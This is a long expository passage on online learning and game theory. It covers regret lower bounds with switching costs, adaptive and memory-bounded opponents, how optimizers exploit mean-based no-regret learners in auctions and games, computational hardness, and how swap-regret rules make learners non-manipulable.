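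In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret much below T^(2/3) over T rounds, even against an opponent that fixes all its losses in advance and only adds 1 to the learner's loss each time it changes arms. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* shows why, using two arms whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million rounds. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the random walk and can't tell whether it has the better arm. It learns which is better only by switching and comparing the losses before and after. These comparisons are so noisy that detecting a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. A learner that avoids switching has to guess, and can expect to lose an extra 0.01 in about half of the million rounds, for a total of about 5,000, which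 is of the same order.

A random walk eventually drifts out of any fixed range, and that proof has to allow for this. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, keep the losses between 0 and 1 by building each round's loss from that of an earlier round, which may be much further back than the previous one. The earlier round's number comes from writing the current round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0. Round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then the starting point. In a million rounds, no chain has more than 20 links, so the losses can't drift far, but a switch still reveals very little.

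Their lower bound on regret for k arms over T rounds is k^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T). Since a penalty for switching is a reaction with a memory of 1, the bound applies to memory-bounded opponents in general, and it matches the rate of mini-batching up to a logarithmic factor. The bound describes how regret grows but gives little information about its size in any particular game. For two arms and a million rounds, it is about 6.

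The theorem also implies that if an algorithm's regret without switching costs is of order √T, as EXP3's is, some sequence of losses forces it to switch actions a number of times that grows almost as fast as T.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) finds the exact rate for switching costs, which is lower than the rate for plain batching by a factor of (log T)^(2/3) when the number of arms is fixed. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within each batch and gives the most weight to losses seen close to a switch, where the comparison is least noisy. The improvement is mainly theoretical so far, because with the constant in the proof, the bound for two arms and a million rounds is about 700,000, compared with 43,000 for batching with EXP3.

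Learners that see the losses of all arms do better against switching costs, with regret of order √T. But if losses may drift, an opponent with a memory of 2 can force even these learners' regret up to order T^(2/3), according to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. Switching rarely is therefore not enough against an opponent that remembers the learner's past choices.

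### Opponents that follow a fixed rule

The hard examples require losses that drift over time. If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a bandit learner can achieve regret very close to √T even with switching costs, and the number of switches it needs grows only as log log T. Several later results recover √T regret against opponents with memory by assuming that the opponent's rule for reacting never changes, as well as some further structure.

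Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, start from a weakness of policy regret, which compares the learner only with fixed actions. Suppose there are two arms, and playing either one incurs a loss of 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Always playing the same arm incurs a total loss of 999,999 over a million rounds, but policy regret is zero because always playing the other arm would have incurred the same loss. Alternating between the arms incurs no loss. A learner that plays in batches of 100 rounds, using one arm per batch, would incur a loss in at least 99 of every 100 rounds.

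Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of actions of any kind, and call the gap complete policy regret. Without more structure in the problem, a learner cannot hope to keep this regret low against an opponent with a long memory. An opponent that remembers 20 rounds could assign a loss of 1 in every round unless the learner has just played a secret sequence of 19 moves, and with two arms there are 524,288 such sequences to try.

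In a tallying bandit, an arm's average loss depends only on how many times the learner played it in the last m rounds. A film site might face this if viewers tire of a genre it keeps recommending. With K arms, the learner has only mK averages to learn, rather than one for each of the K^m possible sequences of recent plays. Malik and colleagues achieve complete policy regret of order mK√T, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can do better than about √(mKT). The assumption suits fatigue and habit better than strategy, because it excludes any opponent that reacts to the order of the learner's moves.

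Many contests also have a state that changes with both sides' moves, such as the position in a board game. In a Markov game, the learner plays T episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. For each episode it chooses a policy, which specifies what to do in every state at every step, and the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies with a policy of its own. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that bounding the opponent's memory is not enough here, even if its response rule never changes. The opponent may respond to two nearly identical policies in completely different ways, so the learner may have to try every policy. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2^50 policies, or about a million billion.

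Nguyen-Tang and Arora add the assumption that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that same state and step. What the learner observes under one policy therefore applies to every other policy that acts the same way there, which makes policy regret of order √T possible. If m is more than 1, the learner must know an upper limit on m, and it repeats each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data. The result covers how much data the learner needs but not how much computation, and the algorithm has to search through the whole list of policies.

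They defend consistency as natural for self-interested opponents, "and not simply a malicious adversary". But a self-interested opponent may also break it. If two cities are different states, a rival that responds to a price cut in one with a price war in the other is not consistent, though the threat may be very profitable.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games where the learner sees only signals of the state. The result mainly assumes that signals from a few successive steps are informative enough to tell different models of the game apart, and that a small change in the learner's policy, as it appears to the opponent, causes only a proportionally small change in the opponent's response. The algorithm keeps one policy for up to 2 episodes, then another for up to 4, then 8, and so on, discarding the first m − 1 episodes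 each time. It drops a policy early if the data contradict the model used to choose it, because otherwise it could keep a bad policy for a fixed fraction of the whole game.

Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T regret in this setting. The proof uses an opponent with no memory, so it doesn't show how much an opponent's memory must increase the learner's regret. Planning is again intractable in general.

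### Do patient opponents forget?

Bounded memory is a reasonable assumption for a switching fee, or for an audience whose tastes depend on what it has watched lately, but it is harder to justify for a strategic opponent. Liu and colleagues consider it too restrictive for repeated games, because an early move can have effects long after m rounds even if every player's strategy depends only on recent rounds.

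For example, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate only if both sides cooperated in the previous round. This rule looks back a single round. But if the learner defects once, the player defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect again in every round after that. The theorems measure memory by the learner's actions, so this player's memory is unlimited and, like the opponent in the impossibility proof, it punishes a single action forever.

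Liu and colleagues propose a broader measure that compares the learner with strategies that react to the history of play. Without limits on memory, regret under this measure is also linear in the worst case. They therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories, which again excludes opponents that punish one early move forever.

Arora relaxes the sharp cutoff by letting the opponent's memory fade by a factor of γ per episode. The learner then has to discard about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes whenever it changes policy. Over a million episodes, that is about 1,450 if γ is 0.99 and 14,500 if γ is 0.999. This model covers opponents that forget gradually, but a patient adversary has little reason to forget, since storing every move the learner has made takes almost no effort. It can also adapt to the defence: if it knows that the learner plays in batches of 1,000 rounds, it can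 keep retaliating for each move for 2,000 rounds, and the theorem no longer applies.

An opponent with a short memory can still do harm. The adviser that saved its lies for the high-stakes rounds and the buyer that refused fair prices both had zero memory, because each followed a script.

The assumption is safest when the learner's circumstances make it true. If a seller deals with a stream of different customers, each of whom has seen only a few of its prices, no customer can react to anything older. But this no longer holds if newcomers can look up the earlier record, as the competitors in the chain-store game could.

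## How does an opponent profit from a learner that has no regret?

An opponent can profit even from a no-regret learner, one whose regret is sublinear, by planning around the learner's rule. Researchers study this as a repeated game between a learner and an optimizer. The optimizer knows the learner's rule and both players' payoffs, and it plans its moves for all T rounds. Every round counts equally, so the optimizer loses nothing by waiting for its gains.

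Without any deception, the optimizer can announce a mix of actions, such as each of two actions half the time, and play that mix in every round while the other player gives its best response. The most it can earn per round this way is the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The optimizer adjusts the mix slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one, and a learner that kept responding differently would build up regret.

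To earn more than that, the optimizer can exploit the way many learners use their records of past payoffs. A learner is mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Formally, if an action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and common versions of EXP3 are mean-based.

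### Free goods, then high prices

The definition comes from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), which reverses the roles of the earlier pricing problem so that the buyer learns and the seller plans. In the paper's example, the good is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the value before it bids and keeps separate records for each value.

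A seller with a fixed price can earn at most about 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller could instead accept only two bids. A bid of 0 gets nothing, and a bid of 1 gets the good at a price the seller sets. In this example, the good is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the other 600.

When the good is worth 1, the buyer always bids 1, since it never pays more than the good is worth. When the good is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, so its total from bidding 1 stays above zero until the end and it keeps bidding 1. When the good is worth 1/4, the earlier gains cover the losses for only 200 of the paid rounds, and then the buyer stops. The seller sells in all of the first 200 paid rounds and in half of the other 400, earning 400 instead of 300.

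The buyer has no regret. In the rounds when the good was worth 1/2, it broke even overall, and it would have done no better by never bidding.

Braverman and colleagues show that a seller who offers more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods, can earn nearly the full average value of the good, which is 600 here. A buyer that would have kept 300 at a fixed price of 1/4 then keeps almost nothing. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, because the same schedule works for any distribution.

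This scheme works only if the buyer considers bidding more than the good is worth, which makes no sense in ordinary advertising auctions. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still earn 350 by always accepting bids of 1/2 but accepting bids of 1/4 only after round 400. From round 401, a buyer with a value of 1 would do better to bid 1/4, but the total for bidding 1/2 stays higher until the final round because of the first 400 rounds.

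Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and others, who found that advertisers' bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the model plausible for advertisers, although low regret alone does not show that a bidder is mean-based.

### Top, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues show that the optimizer can also gain in a small game with no private values. The optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell.

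| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response by the learner gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

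Suppose the game lasts a million rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second half. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50,000 |
| 500,001 to 550,000 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50,000 |
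| 550,001 to 1,000,000 | Bottom | Right | 900,000 | 0 |

While the optimizer plays Top, Left looks slightly good to the learner and Mid looks terrible. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner keeps playing Left for 50,000 rounds. It then moves to Right, because Mid's total is still 450,000 below zero and catches up only in the last round. The original proof replaces 0.1 with a payoff that shrinks as T grows, and the optimizer's total comes to about T.

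The learner ends with a total of zero. Always playing Right or always playing Mid would also have given it zero, and always playing Left would have given it −450,000, so its regret is zero.

A learner using exponential weights mixes between actions when their totals are close, but this changes little. With a standard learning rate, the optimizer still earns more than 880,000, and the learner's regret is only a few hundred.

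Regret does not reflect the manipulation because it compares the learner only with playing a single action in every round, and Mid did badly in the first half. In the last 450,000 rounds, the learner played Right and earned nothing, while Mid would have earned 1 per round. Swap regret includes this loss and is 450,000 here.

*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) also finds sublinear regret in this game, and concludes that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable". The distinction is fair in this example, because the learner would also have earned zero if the optimizer had committed to playing Top and Bottom equally often. The manipulation therefore leaves it no worse off than honest play would. The 450,000 overstates what the learner could have won, since an optimizer facing a quicker learner would not have played Bottom for so long. The buyer in the auction, however, can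 lose nearly all of its surplus.

### Steering the totals

Deng and colleagues treat the search for the best manipulation as a control problem, in which the optimizer steers the learner's state. That state is the learner's running totals, which almost determine its next action, and each move by the optimizer shifts them in a known direction.

Only the differences between totals matter, so a learner with three actions has a state that fits on a flat map. One coordinate is Left's lead over Right, and the other is Mid's lead over Right. Borders divide the map into three regions, according to which action has the highest total. Each round of Top changes the coordinates by +0.1 and −1, and each round of Bottom changes them by −1 and +1. The plan above follows this route:

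1. Start at (0, 0) and play Top until the state reaches (50,000, −500,000), deep inside Left's region.
2. Play Bottom until the state reaches (0, −450,000), on the border between Left and Right.
3. Keep playing Bottom, now earning 2 per round, until the state reaches (−450,000, 0), on the border between Right and Mid.

The optimizer earns 2 only when it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right, and each such round moves the state closer to the region where the learner plays Mid and the optimizer would lose 2. The optimizer therefore spends the first half of the game moving the state away from that region, so that it can earn 2 per round for most of the second half as the state moves back.

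The search for the best route can be limited to routes that change direction only at borders, because within a region only the average of the optimizer's moves matters. It can also ignore a route's overall length, because lengthening every leg in the same proportion leaves the payoff per round unchanged. Deng and colleagues conjecture that against a learner with N actions, the best route has at most N legs or repeats a pattern of at most N legs, which either stays the same size or grows with each repetition.

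### When the optimizer can't gain

Deng and colleagues prove that in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. A no-regret learner is guaranteed nearly its own share of the total, so the optimizer can get little more than the rest.

The same limit holds if the learner has only two actions. The possible swaps are then to always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two wherever they occur. Exchanging them would gain the learner as much as the other two swaps combined, so a learner with low regret also has low swap regret, which prevents the opponent from making a lasting gain in any such game.

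The seller gained even though the buyer in the auction had only two bids. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover games in which the learner's private value changes from round to round. The buyer's strategy had to specify one of the two bids for each of three values, so the buyer had eight possible strategies.

### Can the optimizer compute the best plan?

Deng and colleagues left open how to solve their control problem. Later work shows that no efficient method exists for general games unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of notoriously hard problems have fast solutions.

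Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) proved the first result of this kind in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, but only for a learner that always plays the action with the best record, a rule that doesn't guarantee low regret. They showed only that it is hard to tell whether the optimizer can earn T or at most T − 1, so an efficient method might still have come very close to the best plan.

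Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, closed that gap for learners that use exponential weights. They proved that, unless P = NP, no optimizer that runs in time polynomial in T can always come within cT of the best plan's total, for some constant c > 0. In the worst case, an efficient optimizer therefore falls short of the best plan by an average of at least c per round.

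The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem in the game's payoffs. Each of the optimizer's actions stands for a road between two cities, with a weight of 1 or 2. While the learner favours a road, the optimizer receives that road's weight by playing the same road or one that starts where it ends. The optimizer must play the next road many times before the learner favours it. If the optimizer plays too many roads into or out of the same city, the learner switches for the rest of the game to an action that gives the optimizer nothing. A near-optimal plan therefore traces a heavy tour that visits each city once, and even finding a tour within about 0.1 per cent of the heaviest is NP-hard.

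*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners, provided that γ shrinks fast enough as T grows. The paper also shows that letting the optimizer randomise in every round doesn't help, even if the optimizer only has to match the best plan that doesn't randomise. In a single-round game, by contrast, randomising makes the best commitment easy to compute.

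The proof uses a network in which some points are linked. The optimizer can "activate" a point and then "harvest" it for a reward. If it activates two linked points, the learner may move to an alarm action that gives the optimizer no reward. The optimizer's best total reward therefore depends on the size of the largest set of points with no links between them, and even roughly estimating that size is NP-hard.

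Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in a zero-sum game against a no-regret learner, the optimizer doesn't need to plan ahead. If it best-responds to the learner's current probabilities in each of T rounds, it gets at least T times the value of the game. The value is the amount per round that the optimizer could guarantee against any opponent. No plan can beat T times the value by more than the learner's regret.

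The optimizer's remaining gain is small. Assos and colleagues (2024) study a learner that uses exponential weights with m actions and step size η. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the optimizer can earn at most (ln m)/η + ηT/2 more than T times the game's value over T rounds. With three actions, a step size of 0.001 and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,600. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that reach the learner's maximum regret, up to constant factors that depend on the game.

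Even in a zero-sum game, an opponent's best strategy can be hard to compute if the learner does not have low regret. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that against a learner that always plays the action with the best past record, it is NP-hard for the opponent to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total payoff.

### Why hardness doesn't protect a small game

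These hardness results are for the worst case, and the games in the proofs grow with the horizon, so the results don't protect a learner in a game with two or three actions.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method for finding the optimizer's best play against learners whose next move depends only on how often the optimizer has played each action. Exponential weights with a fixed step size is such a learner if it sees the payoffs of all its actions. The method fills in a table with the optimizer's best possible total payoff for each combination of counts, computing each entry from those for the previous round. For the Top and Bottom game over 1,000 rounds, the table has about 500,000 entries, which a laptop can fill in moments, but with ten optimizer actions it would have more than 10^23.

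Researchers have also found efficient methods for some kinds of larger games. The examples Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list are auctions, contracts, persuasion and play against learners with short memories.

Although the hardness theorems rule out coming close to the maximum in every game, an adversary gains from any plan that beats honest commitment. Deng and colleagues worked out one such plan, Top-then-Bottom, by hand, and it works against every mean-based learner even if the adversary doesn't know the learner's exact formula.

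Even in a small game, an optimizer may have to wait a long time to profit. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game with five optimizer actions in which the optimizer earns nothing for 12,900 rounds. It can then bring every competing total back to zero at once, so that the learner makes the one move that rewards the optimizer.

They also measured how much deception adds in games with random payoffs, again using a learner that plays the action with the best record. On average, the gain over honest commitment was low in general games and much larger in zero-sum games, where it rose with the number of actions. The zero-sum figures don't apply to no-regret learners, which cap the gain in such games. The low average in general games suggests that profitable manipulation may depend on the type of game, though random payoffs may not resemble those in a designed market.

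### Learning what the learner wants

So far, the optimizer has known the learner's payoffs. A real seller or bidder often has to infer them from behaviour. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that an optimizer that doesn't know the payoffs can't always get even the Stackelberg value. This is true even if it knows that the learner has one of just two possible sets of payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner hides enough information to keep the optimizer below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases.

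The optimizer can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues have it explore first and then commit. For example, if the learner takes steps of known size toward actions that pay more, the optimizer plays each of its own actions many times and estimates the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities move. It can't recover the exact payoffs, but it can learn how the learner will respond to each mix of the optimizer's actions. It then commits to a mix slightly inside the region where the learner gives the desired response, so that small estimation errors don't change that response. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the optimizer falls short of the Stackelberg value by a total of order T^(3/4).

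Mean-based learners are harder to probe because earlier rounds affect their choices for a long time. After 100,000 rounds of Top, an optimizer has to play Bottom for another 100,000 rounds to see the response to an even mix. To then see the response to a mix with three times as much Top as Bottom, it needs 200,000 more rounds of Top. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) cites an earlier proof that finding the Stackelberg value this way can take exponentially many rounds in the number of learner actions.

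The optimizer can change its average play in small steps, keeping the changes that help, until it reaches a mix that no small change would improve much. The time this takes is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the accuracy required, and the exponential part is provably unavoidable. In general, such a mix may be far worse than the best one, but it is just as good in security games, where a defender divides guards among possible targets.

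An optimizer may also know the payoffs but not the learner's rule. Ahmadi and colleagues give it a list of candidate rules that each use only the last m rounds. The optimizer computes a short plan for each candidate and treats the plans as the arms of a bandit problem. It earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. This guarantee requires a neutral action that the optimizer can repeat to clear the learner's memory between trials.

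The learner can be just as unsure of its opponent's payoffs, but its side of the problem is computationally easier. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that a learner that knows only a probability distribution over those payoffs can find, in polynomial time, a no-regret rule that is asymptotically optimal among such rules against an opponent that plans around it.

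## Which learning rules remove the gain from manipulation?

In a game between one learner and one optimizer, a learner with low swap regret leaves the optimizer no lasting gain from changing strategy over time. Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played it, with another fixed action. If the learner plays x_t and the optimizer plays y_t in round t, and u is the learner's payoff, then

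swap regret = max_π Σ [u(π(x_t), y_t) − u(x_t, y_t)]

The sum runs over all T rounds. The swap rule π assigns a replacement to every action, and an action may replace itself. A learner with three actions has 27 swap rules. Ordinary regret covers only the three that replace every action with the same one.

### One copy for each action

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to turn an ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. Hartline describes it roughly as follows.

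1. Run one copy of the ordinary rule, such as exponential weights, for each action.
2. In each round, get from every copy a proposed set of probabilities over all the actions.
3. Choose the learner's own probabilities so that drawing an action directly is equivalent to first drawing a copy with those probabilities and then drawing an action from that copy's proposal.
4. When the payoffs arrive, pass them to each copy, scaled down by the probability with which the learner played that copy's action.

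Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A's copy proposes playing A 90 per cent of the time, and B's copy proposes playing A 30 per cent of the time. The learner then plays A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Probabilities that balance this way always exist. A's copy receives three quarters of each payoff and B's copy receives one quarter.

Each copy in effect handles the rounds in which the learner plays that copy's action. Because the copy has low regret, its proposals earn nearly as much in those rounds as any single replacement action would. Step 3 makes the copies' earnings add up to exactly what the learner earns, so the learner earns nearly as much as if it had replaced each of its actions with the best single replacement.

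With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this method can keep swap regret below 2√(kT ln k) over T rounds. For a million rounds, the bound is about 3,600 with three actions and 15,500 with 20. The corresponding bounds on ordinary regret are about 2,100 and 3,500. The method also works for bandit problems if the learner estimates the payoffs it doesn't see.

### Why the manipulation breaks

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round against a learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action and, for each action b, averages the optimizer's moves over the rounds where the learner played b. If b were a clearly worse response to that average mix than some other action, the learner would have gained a lot by replacing b, so its swap regret would be high. So b must be nearly a best response, unless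 the learner hardly ever played it. The optimizer therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mix, which is by definition at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for every other action, so it is true on average over the whole game.

Under the Blum-Mansour rule, the optimizer's plan in the Top-then-Bottom game fails when the learner moves from Left to Right. The plan depends on Mid's bad results from the rounds of Top, but almost all of those results are in Left's copy. Right's copy has little data, and each new round of Bottom adds 1 to Mid's total there and nothing to Right's. If every copy proposes the action with its best total so far, the learner plays Right for about one round and then moves to Mid. The optimizer loses 2 in each round after that and ends about 900,000 down instead of 900,000 up. With exponential weights, the move from Right to Mid takes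 on the order of 10,000 rounds, but the plan still loses heavily.

### How long the protection takes

The guarantee applies in the long run, which is very long in some games. Hartline shows that the optimizer's average payoff is at most the Stackelberg value plus C times the learner's average swap regret, where C depends on the game. The game below, adapted from Hartline's example, has a large C. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

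| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.001 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to any use of Up is Right. But playing Left lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.001 each time and gives the optimizer 1, so C is 1,000. Exponential weights is a protected rule here, because the learner has only two actions. If the learner sets its learning rate for a million rounds and payoffs of up to 1, the optimizer can play Up every round and earn about 400,000, while the learner's regret is only about 400. Over 100 million rounds, with the learning rate adjusted for the longer game, the optimizer's average payoff per round falls from 0.4 to about 0.08.

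### Why other no-regret rules stay exposed

Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct a game that exploits any learning rule without it. The construction starts with a sequence of payoffs on which the rule has high swap regret and gives the optimizer one action for each round. The optimizer's payoff is the amount the learner would gain by making the best swap. The optimizer collects the learner's entire swap regret by playing its actions in order. If it instead commits to a fixed mix, the learner best-responds and cannot gain from a swap, so the optimizer earns at most zero.

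That game can have as many optimizer actions as there are rounds. A later proof works within the learner's own game, using an idea from *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024). The idea is to record in a table how often each pair of moves occurs, since these frequencies determine both players' average payoffs. A rule's menu is the set of all tables an optimizer can produce against it in the long run, including mixtures of them. For a no-swap-regret rule, the menu consists of exactly the tables that result when the optimizer commits to a mix of moves and the learner best-responds, plus mixtures of those tables. All no-swap-regret rules therefore give an optimizer the same long-run choices.

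If a rule has linear swap regret, its menu includes some table outside this set. Because the set is convex, a flat surface can separate it from the outside table. An optimizer whose payoffs are the coefficients of that surface prefers the outside table to anything it could get by committing. A learner that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs can't rule out that it is facing this optimizer.

In two-player games, a no-regret rule is therefore non-manipulable if and only if it is a no-swap-regret rule. The restriction to no-regret rules matters because a learner that always plays the same action is also non-manipulable, since the opponent can't change its play, but its regret may be linear.

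### Private information and sequences of moves

The equivalence covers games where each side picks one action per round from a list. In a Bayesian game, a player has private information. For example, the buyer knows what a good is worth before bidding. In an extensive-form game, such as poker, a player makes several moves in sequence. A pure strategy in these games is a complete plan, with a bid for every possible value or a move for every situation.

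Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, explain why swap regret then becomes ambiguous. Suppose a buyer bids high half the time when the good is worth little, and half the time when it is worth a lot. This could be an even mixture of the plans "always bid high" and "always bid low", or of "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". A swap rule that replaces "always bid high" changes the first mixture but not the second, even though the buyer behaves the same way in both.

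The strictest solution is to treat the learner as choosing among complete plans and apply the ordinary definition of swap regret to those choices. But a buyer with 20 possible values and ten possible bids has 10^20 plans, and the known bounds either grow with the number of plans or shrink extremely slowly. A weaker measure, linear swap regret, allows only swaps that act directly on the probabilities. Learners can minimise it efficiently, but doing so doesn't rule out manipulation.

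Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) propose profile swap regret, which lies between the two. To compute it, one splits the average record of joint play into pairs, each with one strategy for the learner and one for the optimizer. The regret is the total the learner lost by not best-responding in each pair, under the split that makes this total smallest. If it is zero, the record could have come from an optimizer that made a series of honest commitments, with the learner best-responding to each. The researchers prove that sublinear profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for holding the optimizer to its Stackelberg value.

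They also give efficient learning rules that keep profile swap regret to order √T, even though computing this regret for a given record of play is NP-hard. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) presents a much simpler efficient algorithm that keeps both linear and profile swap regret low.

These rules require the learner to see the optimizer's strategy. A learner that sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned must meet a stricter condition to be safe. This could matter in a marketplace, where a bidder may learn what its bids would have won without learning how the seller sets its rules.

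### Two protected learners, one optimizer

A marketplace owner usually faces many sellers at once, each with its own pricing program. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that learners can be manipulated as a group even if each has low swap regret.

In the paper's example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners disagree. Both learners use the Blum-Mansour rule and see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. But they draw their actions independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

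The optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, so neither action ever gets more than one round ahead and p stays almost exactly at one half. No fixed mix can keep the learners so evenly balanced. Even with a fair coin, one side typically leads by about 100 after 10,000 tosses, and both learners then lean the same way and agree more often. Over a million rounds, alternating earns the optimizer about 500,000, compared with roughly 485,000 for the coin. Collina and colleagues prove a much smaller gap, only about 12 per million rounds, but that rate doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

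They compare the optimizer's payoff with that of the best fixed mix against the same learners, because the Stackelberg value is a less reliable benchmark with several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners whose payoffs depend only on coordinating with each other. The optimizer would earn 1 per round if they settled on one option, but they settle on the other and it earns nothing. Neither learner has any regret, and the optimizer cannot make them switch.

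If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single player, and the two-player theory would apply. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do that, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share. Collina and colleagues therefore construct rules that need no shared randomness. These rules steer play toward outcomes where the optimizer uses a fixed mix of actions and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could gain by changing only its own strategy.

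1. Track how far the record of actual play has drifted from a target record made up of such outcomes.
2. Set up an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs and an imaginary optimizer earns more by increasing the drift.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this game. Each learner plays its part, and the equilibrium becomes the next entry in the target record.
4. After the real optimizer moves, update the drift and return to step 2.

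The imaginary optimizer is already increasing the drift as much as it can, so the real one can't increase it further. After T rounds, the distance between average play and the target outcomes is at most √(2/T), or about 0.0014 after a million rounds. A further modification lets an optimizer reach every target outcome by playing a fixed mix, which leaves it no lasting reason to vary its play.

Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient method of joint protection in general games would also find Nash equilibria efficiently. No efficient method of computing these equilibria in general games is known, and most theorists doubt that one exists. The proof constructs an optimizer whose payoff is the most that either of two learners could gain by changing its action, so learners that keep it from profiting must be playing close to a Nash equilibrium. Efficient protection for several learners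 does exist in repeated auctions of a single item.

The joint rules also require every learner to know the others' payoffs and follow the same procedure. An extended version lets the remaining learners protect themselves individually if one drops out. Each learner compares its earnings with what it should earn if the others comply, and switches permanently to the Blum-Mansour rule if the gap grows too large. To make this comparison, it plays a random action about 3 per cent of the time in a million-round game. After the switch, each learner's own swap regret stays low, but the learners lose their joint protection.

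### What the protection costs

The Blum-Mansour rule divides each round's payoffs among copies of an ordinary learning rule, so it learns more slowly at first than the ordinary rule does alone. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, measured the effect by pairing learners with the same nominal learning rate. For each game, they ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds. In the auctions, both bidders valued the good at 1. The winner paid its own bid in the first-price auction and the other's bid in the second-price auction. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. The table gives the first player's average payoff per round.

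| Game | Opponent's rule | Player uses exponential weights | Player uses Blum-Mansour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Exponential weights | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| First-price auction | Blum-Mansour | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Second-price auction | Exponential weights | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second-price auction | Blum-Mansour | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Battle of the sexes | Exponential weights | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Battle of the sexes | Blum-Mansour | 0.70 | 0.48 |

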